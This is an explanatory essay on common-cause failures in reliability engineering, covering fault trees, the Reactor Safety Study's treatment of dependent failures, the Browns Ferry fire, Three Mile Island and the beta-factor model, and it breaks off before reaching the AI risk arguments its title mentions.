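# Common-cause failures: how reliability engineering learned not to assume independence, and what that means for AI risk arguments

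## Redundancy, independence and common-cause failure

Common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components, within the period that matters, through one shared cause. It is a subject in reliability engineering, the discipline of estimating how often equipment fails and designing systems to tolerate failures. It matters most where engineers rely on redundancy, which means having more components than the task needs so that the system still works if some fail. Engineers usually calculated the benefit of redundancy by multiplying the failure probabilities of the separate parts. From about 1970 onward, those working on nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft, which all depend on redundancy, found that this calculation could be wrong by factors of ten to many thousands. Some arguments about risks from artificial intelligence multiply a chain of probabilities in the same way, so the engineers'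 experience is relevant to them too.

A simple calculation shows why redundancy is attractive. Suppose a reactor has three trains of emergency cooling, each a complete set of equipment that can perform the safety function alone, and each train fails on one demand in a hundred. If the trains fail independently, all three fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or one in a million. Adding two trains no better than the first has cut the risk by a factor of 10,000. Testing could not practically show that a single train was that reliable, because it would take millions of tests.

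All of this depends on the word "independently". Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), gives two examples: successive tosses of a fair coin, and two components that run in parallel in isolation from each other. Independence is a safe assumption for the coin. But if two real pumps sit in one building, come from one factory and are maintained by one crew, we have to examine the pumps and the people involved to learn whether the pumps are isolated in this sense, because arithmetic cannot settle it.

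### The product rule

The rule that always holds for two events uses a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For a longer list, each new factor is conditional on everything before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the events are independent, the conditions make no difference, and the rule reduces to the special case P(A) × P(B) × P(C). Stamatelatos and colleagues apply the full rule to an explosion of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. They multiply the probability that the fuel pump leaks, the probability that the leak is large enough to explode given that there is one, and the probability that it meets an ignition source given a leak of that size. They insist that the analyst include the conditions in each event's description, because a probability for "leak is large" means little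 unless the reader knows which leaks it refers to.

Multiplying the failure rates of the three cooling trains assumes that the second fails only once in a hundred times even when the first has failed, and that the third fails only once in a hundred times when the other two have. Suppose some of the first train's failures come from debris in the cooling water, and that this raises the second train's chance of failing when the first has failed to 0.1, and the third's chance when both others have failed to 0.5. The probability that all three fail is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005. That is 500 times the one-in-a-million figure, even though each train's individual failure rate can be the same as before.

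Correlation gives another way to measure the same thing. Let two events each have probability p. Score each event 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The average of the product of the two scores is then P(both), their covariance is P(both) − p², and each score has variance p(1 − p). The correlation r is the covariance divided by that variance, which rearranges to

P(both) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00099. The total is 0.00109, about eleven times the value under independence. The second component fails in roughly 11% of the cases where the first has failed, instead of 1%.

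A correlation of 0.1, which many fields would count as weak, dominates the joint probability of rare events. The second term exceeds the first once r is slightly larger than p, so the more reliable the components, the less correlation it takes to invalidate a calculation that assumes independence. With p = 0.001 and the same r of 0.1, the true probability is about a hundred times what that calculation gives. For three or more components, the correlations between pairs do not determine the probability that all of them fail, which is one reason to look for the shared causes themselves.

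### All of them, or at least one

Dependence does not make every kind of failure more likely. The probability that at least one of two events happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Positive dependence raises the last term, which is subtracted, so the total falls. When failures cluster on the same occasions, there are more occasions on which nothing fails.

The same holds for longer lists, as an invented case with three trains shows. Suppose each train still fails once in a hundred demands overall, but half of those failures occur under a bad condition, perhaps silty water, that is present on only 1% of demands. Each train then fails half the time under that condition and about once in 200 on all other demands. Within either condition, the trains fail independently.

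| Case, with each train failing on 1% of demands | All trains fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two trains, independent | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two trains, correlation 0.1 | 0.00109 | 0.0189 |
| Three trains, independent | 0.000001 | 0.0297 |
| Three trains, shared bad condition | 0.00125 | 0.0237 |

The bad condition multiplies the chance of losing all three trains by 1,250 and lowers the chance of losing at least one by about a fifth. (Negative dependence, where one failure makes another less likely, has the opposite effect in both columns.) So wrongly assuming independence is slightly pessimistic if any single failure brings the system down, but optimistic if the system goes down only when everything fails. Redundant systems are designed to be the second kind, and there the error can be enormous.

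### Fault trees, cut sets and event trees

Real systems mix the two kinds, so engineers keep track of them with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a system failure into combinations of component failures joined by AND and OR. The analyst starts with the unwanted event at the top, identifies its immediate causes, then the causes of those, and stops at failures for which data exist.

Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault tree analysis for the launch control system of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, date its development to 1961. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in about 1963 for a later version of the missile, credits the concept to a Bell report of September 1962. Boeing wanted to know the probabilities of an inadvertent launch and of a faulty launch. Its sample tree shows three ways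 an inadvertent launch could happen: a fault in the chain of command could wrongly start the launch sequence, random failures could open the silo and fire the engine without the sequence, or the sequence could start partway through after random failures had completed the earlier steps. Each contractor drew trees for its own equipment, and an integrating contractor joined them. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, three top events were enough for an overview of the whole weapon system.

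Their handbook also has an example small enough to work by hand, a system that sprays water over a launch pad. Two pumps, either of which can supply the water alone, feed a single valve. A means that pump 1 fails, B that pump 2 fails, and C that the valve fails closed. No water reaches the pad if C happens, or if A and B both happen. {C} and {A, B} are therefore the system's minimal cut sets, combinations of failures that are enough to fail the system but would not be if any one failure were removed.

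In a larger tree the cut sets are less obvious, and the analyst finds them with Boolean algebra, the algebra of AND and OR. One tree for the same system is "(A or B or C) and (C or (A and B))". Multiplying this out gives combinations such as "A and C" and "A and B and C". Any other combination that contains C is redundant because C alone fails the system, so only "C" and "A and B" remain.

The pruning matters when calculating the probability of failure. Suppose each pump fails on 1% of demands and the valve on 0.01%. An analyst who calculated the probabilities of the unpruned tree's two halves separately and multiplied them would get about 0.02 × 0.0002, or four in a million. If the pumps fail independently, the correct answer is 0.0001 for the valve plus 0.0001 for the pair of pumps, or two in ten thousand. The first result is fifty times too low because the same three components appear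 in both halves, so the halves are not independent. Boolean algebra accounts for this kind of dependence automatically if the analyst has drawn the shared component and given it the same name wherever it appears.

A fault tree analysis does not catch a dependence that nobody has drawn in the tree. If the two pump failures have a correlation of 0.1, the probability of the second cut set rises from 0.0001 to 0.00109 and the total from 0.0002 to about 0.0012, a sixfold increase, but the tree looks the same. The dangerous step is multiplying the probabilities within a cut set, because that assumes the failures are independent. Adding up the cut sets is harmless by comparison, since the sum can only overstate the total, and Stamatelatos and colleagues put the error at about ten percent or less when each probability is below 0.1.

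After the launch-pad fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, NASA hired Boeing to assess the risk, and Stott and colleagues report that the work included a fault tree for the entire Apollo system. By their account, event trees entered risk assessment only in 1975, with the Reactor Safety Study, an American estimate of the risk from nuclear power plants. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a fire on the pad, and branches at each protective system according to whether that system works. The probability at each branch is conditional on the path so far. For example, if the fire crew's hoses draw on the same water supply as the spray system, the hoses are more likely to run dry on the branch where the spray has already failed.

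Fault trees usually supply the probabilities for those branches. The combined method, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates accident frequencies from the probabilities of the component failures and events that lead to them. An assessment of something like the Space Shuttle can involve tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees, so there are many places where analysts could omit a dependence between failures.

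### An estimate of one in 400 trillion

Boeing's ground rules for the Minuteman fault trees told contractors to assume that failures occur "in a random manner". Random failures are not necessarily independent, but the assumption leads an analyst to treat them that way, giving each part its own failure rate and multiplying the rates for a combination of parts. In *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Rubel (1976) wrote that the building block of the whole method was "the random independent failure of a component". He thought this clearly simplistic but enormously useful, partly because engineers had worked to make it true by separating redundant parts from one another and from outside harm. The tiger in his title stands for the dependent failures that still occurred.

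By then the nuclear industry had already argued over how likely common-cause failures were, as Wellock (2021) describes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Disturbances such as the loss of a reactor's feedwater happen about once a year at a plant, and the reactor should respond by shutting itself down. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the US government's reactor safety committee, estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand demands. He included causes that defeat redundancy, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect common to all the relays. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

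General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds of a disturbance without a shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, called the figure "nonsense". Estimates from other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain ran from one in 100 to one in 10,000. General Electric's figure was about 400 billion times smaller than Epler's. It is hard to see how the company could have reached it except by multiplying several small probabilities as though the failures were independent. Operating experience could not have confirmed the figure, since, as Wellock notes, even a target of one in ten million would have taken generations of operation to verify.

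### What counts as a common-cause failure

Engineers have never fully agreed on a definition. A technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, *On the definition of common-cause failures*, puts it bluntly: the term "means different things to different people". The most influential attempt in the nuclear field is in NUREG/CR-5485, a guide that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1998. It sets four criteria:

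1. Two or more components fail or are in a degraded state. This includes defects that turn up in a test and would have caused a failure on a real demand.
2. The failures fall close enough together in time to put the success of the system's task in doubt.
3. They result from a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism, something that exposes all the components to that cause.
4. Each failure lies within the boundary that the analyst has drawn around the component.

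The last criterion matters because it excludes functional dependences. Two pumps that share a power supply, for example, will both stop if the supply fails. The fault lies outside the pumps, and the analyst can draw the supply beneath each of them in the fault tree, so the algebra identifies it as a cut set with one member. In a cascade, the failure of one component causes the next to fail, as when one of two pumps trips and the other burns out under the full load. Analysts model cascades explicitly as well, with a conditional probability for the second failure.

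Risk analysts use "common-cause failure" largely for the dependences that remain after they have modelled all the ones they can identify. Stamatelatos and colleagues give typical examples: a design flaw that inspection missed, check valves that a crew installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards, several valves left in the wrong position after maintenance, and vibration, moisture or contamination that affects every component at once. They add that an analyst who has already modelled a particular maintenance error in the tree should not also count it as a common cause. The same accident may therefore be a common-cause failure in a coarse model and a modelled dependence in a finer one, so a rate of common-cause failure can be interpreted only together with the model it came from.

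The third criterion combines two ideas, the root cause and the coupling factor. Suppose a vessel has two relief valves, which open to release pressure before it bursts. A technician calibrates both from one written procedure that gives too high a pressure, so neither valve opens in time when the pressure rises. The root cause, the reason a component failed, is the wrong setting. The coupling factor, which exposes several components to the same root cause, is the shared procedure. If the technician had used the faulty procedure on only one valve, the root cause would have been the same, but the other valve would have protected the vessel.

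Root causes and coupling also have different remedies. Correcting the procedure removes the root cause, and so prevents both single and double failures of this type. Giving the second valve to another technician with separately written instructions doesn't change either valve's failure rate, but it weakens the coupling that defeats the redundancy. To decide which components to group as vulnerable to common-cause failure, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) look for similarity in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, which are in effect coupling factors.

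Older writers, including Rubel, use the term "common-mode" failure. This is less exact than "common-cause" because a failure mode is how a component fails, not why. The two relief valves did share a mode, since both failed to open. But a single flood might stop a pump from starting and jam a motor-driven valve open, causing two different failure modes. Two valves might also both stick shut, one from corrosion and the other from an unrelated wiring fault. They would share a mode but not a cause, and multiplying their individual failure probabilities could be valid.

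### Putting the shared cause into the calculation

Rubel broke the probability of such a failure into three factors, each conditional on the ones before: that a shared weakness exists, through design, manufacture, installation, calibration or maintenance; that it goes undiscovered until the system is needed; and that conditions at that time activate it. The second factor makes common causes especially dangerous. Rubel observed that routine tests find an ordinary broken component, whereas finding a shared weakness depends more on chance.

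One of his cases shows how much the third factor can vary. Three emergency generators failed to take up their load because extreme cold, in an engine room with too little heating, had made their speed governors sluggish. The weakness would not have shown on a mild day, but a plant is also relatively likely to lose its outside power, and so need the generators, in severe cold. Rubel's estimates for the third factor, which he described as his own cursory judgments, ran from one in a thousand to certainty, with the top of the range for cold weather that itself brings down the outside supply. He also doubted that fault trees would have helped much to find the causes he reviewed, most of which were fairly obvious once someone looked at the equipment.

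A fault tree can still help analysts spot possible common-cause failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise suspicion of any minimal cut set made up of identical components, since a single manufacturing defect could make them all fail. In their example, three redundant components each fail with probability one in a thousand, so the probability of all three failing independently is one in a billion. If 1% of failures come from a cause that disables all three, the probability of losing all three this way is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a hundred thousand, which is 10,000 times the independent figure. If only one failure in a thousand has a shared cause, the result is still 1,000 times the independent figure.

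Engineers correct for common causes by adding events to the tree. Stott and colleagues work through a system of three components that fails when any two of them fail. Without common causes, it has three minimal cut sets, one for each pair. Allowing for common causes adds four more, one for each pair that a shared cause might disable and one for all three together. Each addition is a single event, so its probability isn't multiplied by another small probability. The independent pairs remain in the sum, but when the components are reliable, nearly all the risk comes from the added events. Most of the uncertainty is then in a quantity such as the 1% in the NASA example, which engineers came to call the beta factor.

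## The Reactor Safety Study and its critics, 1975 to 1982

The Reactor Safety Study was the first full attempt to estimate the accident risk of nuclear plants from the failure probabilities of their parts. Its treatment of common-cause failures became the most fiercely disputed part of its mathematics. Engineers usually call the study WASH-1400, after its document number. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, launched it in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Saul Levine of the Commission's staff led the work, which involved more than fifty people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over regulation, published the final version in October 1975.

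The Reactor Safety Study aimed to identify every accident sequence that mattered, find its probability, and work out its consequences, according to Robert Budnitz, who later helped to review it (quoted in Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Most safety specialists thought there was too little data for this, and earlier attempts supported their doubts. In 1965 a contractor had told the Commission that a catastrophic accident had a probability of between 10⁻⁸ (one in a hundred million) and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between such accidents. According to Bartel, the Commission recognised that the problem was estimating common-cause accidents.

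Rasmussen's team arrived at a far more plausible figure for the probability of a core melt, in which overheated fuel melts: 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in 20,000 years of running one reactor. They gave an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, so the true value might lie anywhere between about 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The team studied only two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to a hundred reactors.

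Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, presented the first estimates to Congress in 1974 and compared a major accident to drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Unlike two hands from a well-shuffled deck, a reactor's safety systems did not fail independently, and the odds of their failing could not be calculated exactly.

### How Rasmussen's team treated shared causes

The team considered dependence, although the study's later reputation might suggest otherwise. NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the study, discusses "common mode" failures at length, with separate parts on how event trees and fault trees deal with them. The team thought the subject important enough to print some thirty pages on it word for word in both the main report and the appendix.

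In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC commissioned the review that uncovered this repetition. The seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, included earlier critics and defenders of the study. Their report, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, is still the best guide to what went wrong.

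Rasmussen's team had argued that every component's failure probability is partly independent and partly shared, so analysts should allow for common causes throughout the calculation rather than treat them as a separate list of accidents. The reviewers accepted this principle but objected that the team had applied it only to event trees already selected for other reasons, mainly because ordinary analysis gave them an appreciable chance of leading to a core melt.

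A hypothetical example shows why the order matters. Suppose an accident requires four failures, each with a probability of one in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the accident's probability is 10⁻⁸, and a sensible analyst with thousands of sequences to review would drop it. But if one in a hundred of the first component's failures comes from a cause that disables all four components, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁴, ten thousand times higher. An analyst who then corrects only the remaining sequences for common causes will miss this one.

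### Three control rods and a square root

The team often could not say how strongly the failures in the sequences they kept depended on one another. They calculated one probability assuming no dependence and another assuming a great deal, then took a value in between. This was the "square-root bounding model". The reviewers thought it attracted so much anger partly because it was so well defined. Critics could check the working, while on most other points each side could only tell the other that it was wrong.

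The most notorious case concerned control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. Engineers call an emergency shutdown of this kind a scram. Lewis and colleagues reproduce the calculation for three given adjacent rods in a boiling-water reactor, the type at Peach Bottom:

1. One rod fails with probability 10⁻⁴, a figure from experimental data.
2. If the rods fail independently, all three fail with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹². This is the lower model.
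3. The upper model assumes that on 1% of the occasions when one rod fails, all three do. That gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶.
4. The estimate is the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product: √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

The reasoning behind the last step began soundly. If analysts do not know which of several models is correct, they can give each model M a weight Q(M), their degree of belief in it, and average the failure probabilities P(M) that the models produce:

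P = sum of Q(M) × P(M)

This works if the list covers every possibility and the models do not overlap. A complete list was too hard to draw up, so the team used only two models. They assumed that the true value followed a log-normal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the two models lay at equal distances on either side of its centre. The midpoint between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ on a logarithmic scale is 10⁻⁹.

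The reviewers wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They considered the lower model absurdly low and saw no reason to believe that the upper model was equally far from the truth in the other direction. They also saw no reason to choose a log-normal distribution. A normal distribution would have given the arithmetic mean of the two models, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which the reviewers rounded to about 10⁻⁶.

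| Assumption about the three rods | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 10⁻¹² |
| Geometric mean (the team's estimate) | 10⁻⁹ |
| Ordinary average of the two models | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% of single failures disable all three | 10⁻⁶ |

The choice of average therefore changed the answer by a factor of 500, with no new fact about control rods.

The weighted sum also shows how much confidence the team's figure implied. To get 10⁻⁹ from these two models, an analyst must give the upper one a weight of about 0.1%, which means being 99.9% sure that the rods fail independently. Nobody on the team had claimed to be that sure, but their use of the square root hid that their calculation implied it.

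The method also gives an odd result when a fourth rod is added. Under independence, the probability that all four fail is 10⁻¹⁶. The upper model's estimate stays at 10⁻⁶, because a cause that disables the whole group does so however many rods are in it. The geometric mean falls a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹¹, even though the extra rod may give no protection against such a cause.

Even if one accepts the log-normal distribution, 10⁻⁹ is its median, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. The average is far greater because a few high values pull it up. If 5% of the distribution lies below 10⁻¹² and 5% lies above 10⁻⁶, the average is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the upper model's value.

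The 1% was the only number in the calculation that described a shared cause. The team claimed some experimental support for it, but then reduced its influence by averaging it with a model that had very little to do with real rods. Engineers later dropped the averaging and estimated this kind of fraction directly, as the beta factor.

### What a stuck relay suggested

The reviewers preferred to start from an actual failure. During a test at Kahl, an American-designed boiling-water reactor in West Germany, operators found that the scram system would not work. All the new relays in its circuit had the same defect. The manufacturer had not properly cured their protective plastic coating, so the springs could not open them when the current stopped. People like Epler had already been worried about this case.

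NRC staff counted Kahl as one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. A failed scram system does harm only if the plant needs it before somebody discovers the fault. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, which is 1/26 of a year. The chance of finding the system dead on a given demand is then

1.5 × 10⁻³ × 1/26 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

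This was four to five times the study's estimate of scram failure, which must therefore have been between 1.2 and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The figure of 10⁻⁹ covered only three particular rods, but a reactor has many such groups, and its scram system can fail in other ways. After comments on their 1974 draft, the team had already tripled their estimate of the probability of failing to stop the chain reaction in some boiling-water reactor accidents.

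A single failure is weak evidence for a failure rate. The reviewers noted that Kahl might have been the one event that happened to occur out of a large number of very unlikely ones. But engineers had found and corrected a similar relay problem at the Monticello plant in the United States during tests before it began operating, which makes a fluke less plausible. The study's largest source of risk for boiling-water reactors was disturbances that require a shutdown, and that result depended heavily on the estimate of how often the scram would fail.

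A factor of four or five is small compared with the factor of billions between General Electric's estimate and Epler's. WASH-1400's square-root method was indefensible, but the study's final estimate for this system changed by less than a factor of ten when it was revised in light of experience.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and final versions of the study, a fire started in the cable spreading room beneath the control room at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. It burned for about seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, of which 628 were important to safety. Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of its own.

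The diagram showed these as separate systems with backups, but the builders had run cables for redundant systems close together, violating rules meant to stop a fire in one cable tray from disabling them all. The pumps could fail together without sharing a defect because the shared location of their cables was enough of a coupling factor.

Workers improvised to keep the cores covered with water. Lochbaum, who later worked at the plant with some of them, describes people fetching wooden spools of cable from a warehouse and rolling them across open ground to bring power to vital equipment. Unit 1's operators used relief valves to keep the pressure in the reactor low. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire, and the worst moment came about five and a half hours in, when the other four failed too. That left only a pump for driving control rods to supply replacement water. The pump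 was not designed for this purpose and could not have supplied enough in the long run, but workers repaired the valves in time.

Rasmussen's team analysed the fire for the final version of the study. They wanted to know how likely it was that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter and boiling away its water faster. They assumed an exponential distribution, in which a working valve has the same chance of failing in every hour, however long it has already been in use. The chance that it has failed by time t is then

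1 − e^(−t/t₀)

where t₀ is the average time to failure. The team had a single observation, so they set t₀ to five and a half hours. At t = t₀ the formula gives 1 − 1/e, or 63%, and they took this as the probability of an earlier failure. It would have given 63% whatever the observed time had been.

All four valves ran on compressed air from one accumulator, and the operators had opened and closed them so often that the air ran out, so the failures were not random. Lewis and colleagues compared the team's calculation to seeing a car travel 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it had a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next tank.

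The mistake did not necessarily make the plant look safer than it was. The exponential formula gives a 17% chance of failure in the first hour, which is hard to believe if the accumulator started full, unless the operators had used the valves much more heavily. The formula left out the mechanism, so it did not show that the four valves would stop together or that a larger air supply would have kept them all working. An analyst who had known about the accumulator could have drawn it in the fault tree as an ordinary shared supply.

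The team concluded from this analysis that a fire like the one at Browns Ferry had about one chance in 300 of leading to a core melt. The reviewers declined to say whether that was better or worse than other estimates, because they could identify few truly random elements in the accident. They wanted the industry to stop arguing over whether the fire was a "near miss" and use it as data on human behaviour, quality control and common causes.

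The NRC later addressed the coupling directly. Lochbaum describes rules from 1980 that required plants either to keep the cables of safety equipment well away from those of its backups or to enclose one set in material that would outlast a fire.

### Fires and earthquakes as common causes

The draft of WASH-1400 contained no numerical estimate for large electrical fires. The team added one to the final version after Browns Ferry, and reported that it made no significant difference to the total. The reviewers were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little as the team believed.

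Earthquakes were the clearest example. The team reasoned that an earthquake would have to disable at least two safety systems to melt the core, and used the square-root method again to estimate how often both would fail. That method gives equal weight to a model in which the systems fail independently, which is especially hard to justify for earthquakes because they shake the whole plant at once. The team also forgot to multiply by the number of pairs of systems that could fail. Other researchers, using different assumptions, had found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk, and the reviewers said that no one had yet done the work needed to settle the question.

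The reviewers thought the main protection against fires, floods, earthquakes, explosions, storms, major electrical failures, sabotage and human error was for operators to prevent them or build defences against each, rather than to improve the calculations. These hazards are mostly known in advance. For ordinary accident sequences, the reviewers were content to rely on redundancy and careful engineering.

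Their reason was partly that independent failures give warning. If an accident requires three independent events to coincide, each with a probability of one in a hundred, the chance of an accident over 10,000 opportunities is only about 1%. By then each event will have happened about a hundred times, so engineers can measure its frequency and correct its causes. But a common cause may produce all three events the first time it occurs.

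### What the reviewers concluded

Lewis and colleagues listed "an inadequate treatment of common cause failure" among the weaknesses that could have made WASH-1400 too optimistic, along with doubts about whether the team had found all the important accident sequences. But they said they could not determine whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low.

Other substantial errors overstated the risk. The team had often chosen pessimistic values for uncertain quantities, as regulators habitually did, and had given almost no credit for trained people's ability to improvise. Browns Ferry was evidence of errors in both directions, since a shared cause disabled the safety systems and the workers saved the reactor anyway. The reviewers had no way to weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

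The reviewers were certain, however, that the study understated its error bands. They thought a factor of five was too small but could not say what the right figure was. Besides common causes, they blamed thin data, poor statistics and uncertainties that the team had failed to carry through the calculation. In the control rod analysis, for example, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of a million, and the square-root method combined them into a single number that did not show the gap. Where the data could not support one number, the reviewers wanted analysts to publish bounds, if they were narrow enough to be useful.

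They still judged the combination of fault trees and event trees sound, and urged the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, dissented in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be confident that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by operating experience. By 1978 American plants had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt, enough to rule out a rate of one in a hundred per reactor-year but far too few to confirm one in 20,000.

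In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and warned against uncritical use of its absolute risk figures.

### Two closed valves at Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its main supply of feedwater, which carries heat away through the steam generators. The reactor shut down and the emergency feedwater pumps started, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Staff had probably left both valves closed after a test two days earlier, and the operators took eight minutes to notice.

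These may not have been two separate mistakes. A crew that closes two valves for the same test, following the same procedure, can leave both closed by skipping one step, and a second line gives very little protection against that.

A stuck relief valve on the reactor's own cooling circuit, rather than the closed valves, led to the core melting. The relief valve had opened when the pressure rose and failed to close, but the control panel gave the impression that it had shut. As Bartel describes, coolant escaped while the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that they needed. The missing feedwater added to the confusion in the first few minutes, but the operators could have recovered from it.

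The Reactor Safety Study held up better after the Three Mile Island accident than people might have expected given the NRC's recent embarrassment. It had not foreseen the exact sequence of events, and the plant was of a different design from the one it had analyzed. But it had identified small coolant leaks and human errors as major contributors to risk when most safety work concentrated on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to this finding.

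The accident at Three Mile Island also allowed a rough check of the study's estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year. Suppose American reactors had run for 400 reactor-years by then, a round figure for the "several hundred" in the 1978 review. The estimate implies 0.02 core melts in that time, or about a 2% chance of at least one. At the top of the team's error band, 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance about 10%. Given one accident in 400 reactor-years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻². The lower end is only slightly above the estimate by Rasmussen's team. Three Mile Island made that estimate look optimistic, especially given its narrow error band, but a single event was too little evidence to tell by how much. The comparison is also loose because the core only partly melted.

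### Counting the accidents that almost happened

The 1978 reviewers had suggested learning more from experience by studying precursors, events that complete part of the path to an accident. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) did this for the years 1969 to 1979 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They and their colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory screened about 19,400 reports of incidents at American plants, examined 529 closely and identified 169 precursors.

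For each precursor, they estimated the probability that it would have led to severe core damage. Suppose a plant finds that its emergency feedwater has been out of order for a month. If the plant loses its main feedwater about once a year, the chance of needing the emergency supply in that month is 1/12. If the remaining backup fails once in fifty demands, the chance of core damage is 1/12 × 1/50, or one in 600. Fifty-two of the 169 real precursors had a probability of one in a thousand or higher.

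This approach dealt with part of the independence problem by starting from failures that had really occurred. When a fire had disabled several systems together, the analysts didn't have to guess how strongly those systems depended on one another. But they still had to multiply probabilities for the defences that had not yet failed, so they could miss dependence among those.

The results added up to between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ cases of severe core damage per reactor-year. That is 34 to 90 times the core-melt estimate in WASH-1400, well outside its uncertainty factor of five. The largest contributors were Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire, and an incident at the Rancho Seco plant in California that disabled much of the instrumentation outside the reactor. Human error contributed to about 38% of the significant precursors.

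The NRC later described the report as controversial because of its comparatively high estimate. Some of the best objections were in the report's opening pages. Three Mile Island accounted for about half the total, so most of the uncertainty about how often such an accident would happen carried over to the estimate. In the preface, William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre responsible for the work, asked whether anyone could have said in early 1979 that such an accident would happen once in four years or once in a hundred. He reported that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. The analysts had also used generic event trees for plants that differed from one another, and relied on judgment to estimate how often operators would have repaired a failed system in time.

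Cottrell thought it quite likely that there was no statistically significant difference between the precursor estimate and WASH-1400's. That is possible, because a hundredfold reduction would bring the precursor estimate down to between 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, slightly below the WASH-1400 figure. But a hundredfold reduction is at the extreme end of his range, and a correction from the middle of the range would still leave the WASH-1400 estimate too low.

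The individual frequencies and failure probabilities agreed better than the totals. Many of those that Minarick and Kukielka derived from operating events were within a factor of ten of the medians in WASH-1400. Errors of that size can still compound, since two probabilities that are each six times too low make their product 36 times too low. But the agreement suggests that the WASH-1400 team had not wildly misjudged how often individual things go wrong, and that much of the remaining doubt concerned what happens when they go wrong together.

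Plants changed their equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, a sequel covering 1980 and 1981, found signs that the average frequency of severe core damage had already fallen. Budnitz was one of the seven people who had declared in 1978 that they could not tell whether WASH-1400's accident frequencies were right. Four decades after the study, he thought that they had been "more or less right" and that it had missed no important sequences.

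## The beta-factor model

General Atomic was designing gas-cooled reactors when Karl Fleming, an engineer there, proposed directly using the kind of fraction that Rasmussen's team had averaged away in their control rod calculation. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat's *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause* dates his model to 1974, while other writers give 1975. The review found 20 versions of the model in the literature, including the original.

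### Splitting the failure probability

The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes assumed to fail the whole redundant group. If a train fails with probability Q when called on, β divides Q into two parts:

independent part = (1 − β)Q

shared part = βQ

Each failure belongs to only one of the two parts, and the parts add up to Q. A higher β therefore makes it more likely that when one train fails, the others are out of action too, but it doesn't make any single train less reliable.

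A system of m trains that needs only one of them can fail in two ways. All m trains may fail for separate reasons, with probability ((1 − β)Q)^m. Or a shared cause may disable them all at once, with probability βQ, which enters the calculation once however many trains there are. Together these give

P(system fails) = ((1 − β)Q)^m + βQ

(The sum counts twice the occasions on which both happen, but these are rare enough to ignore.)

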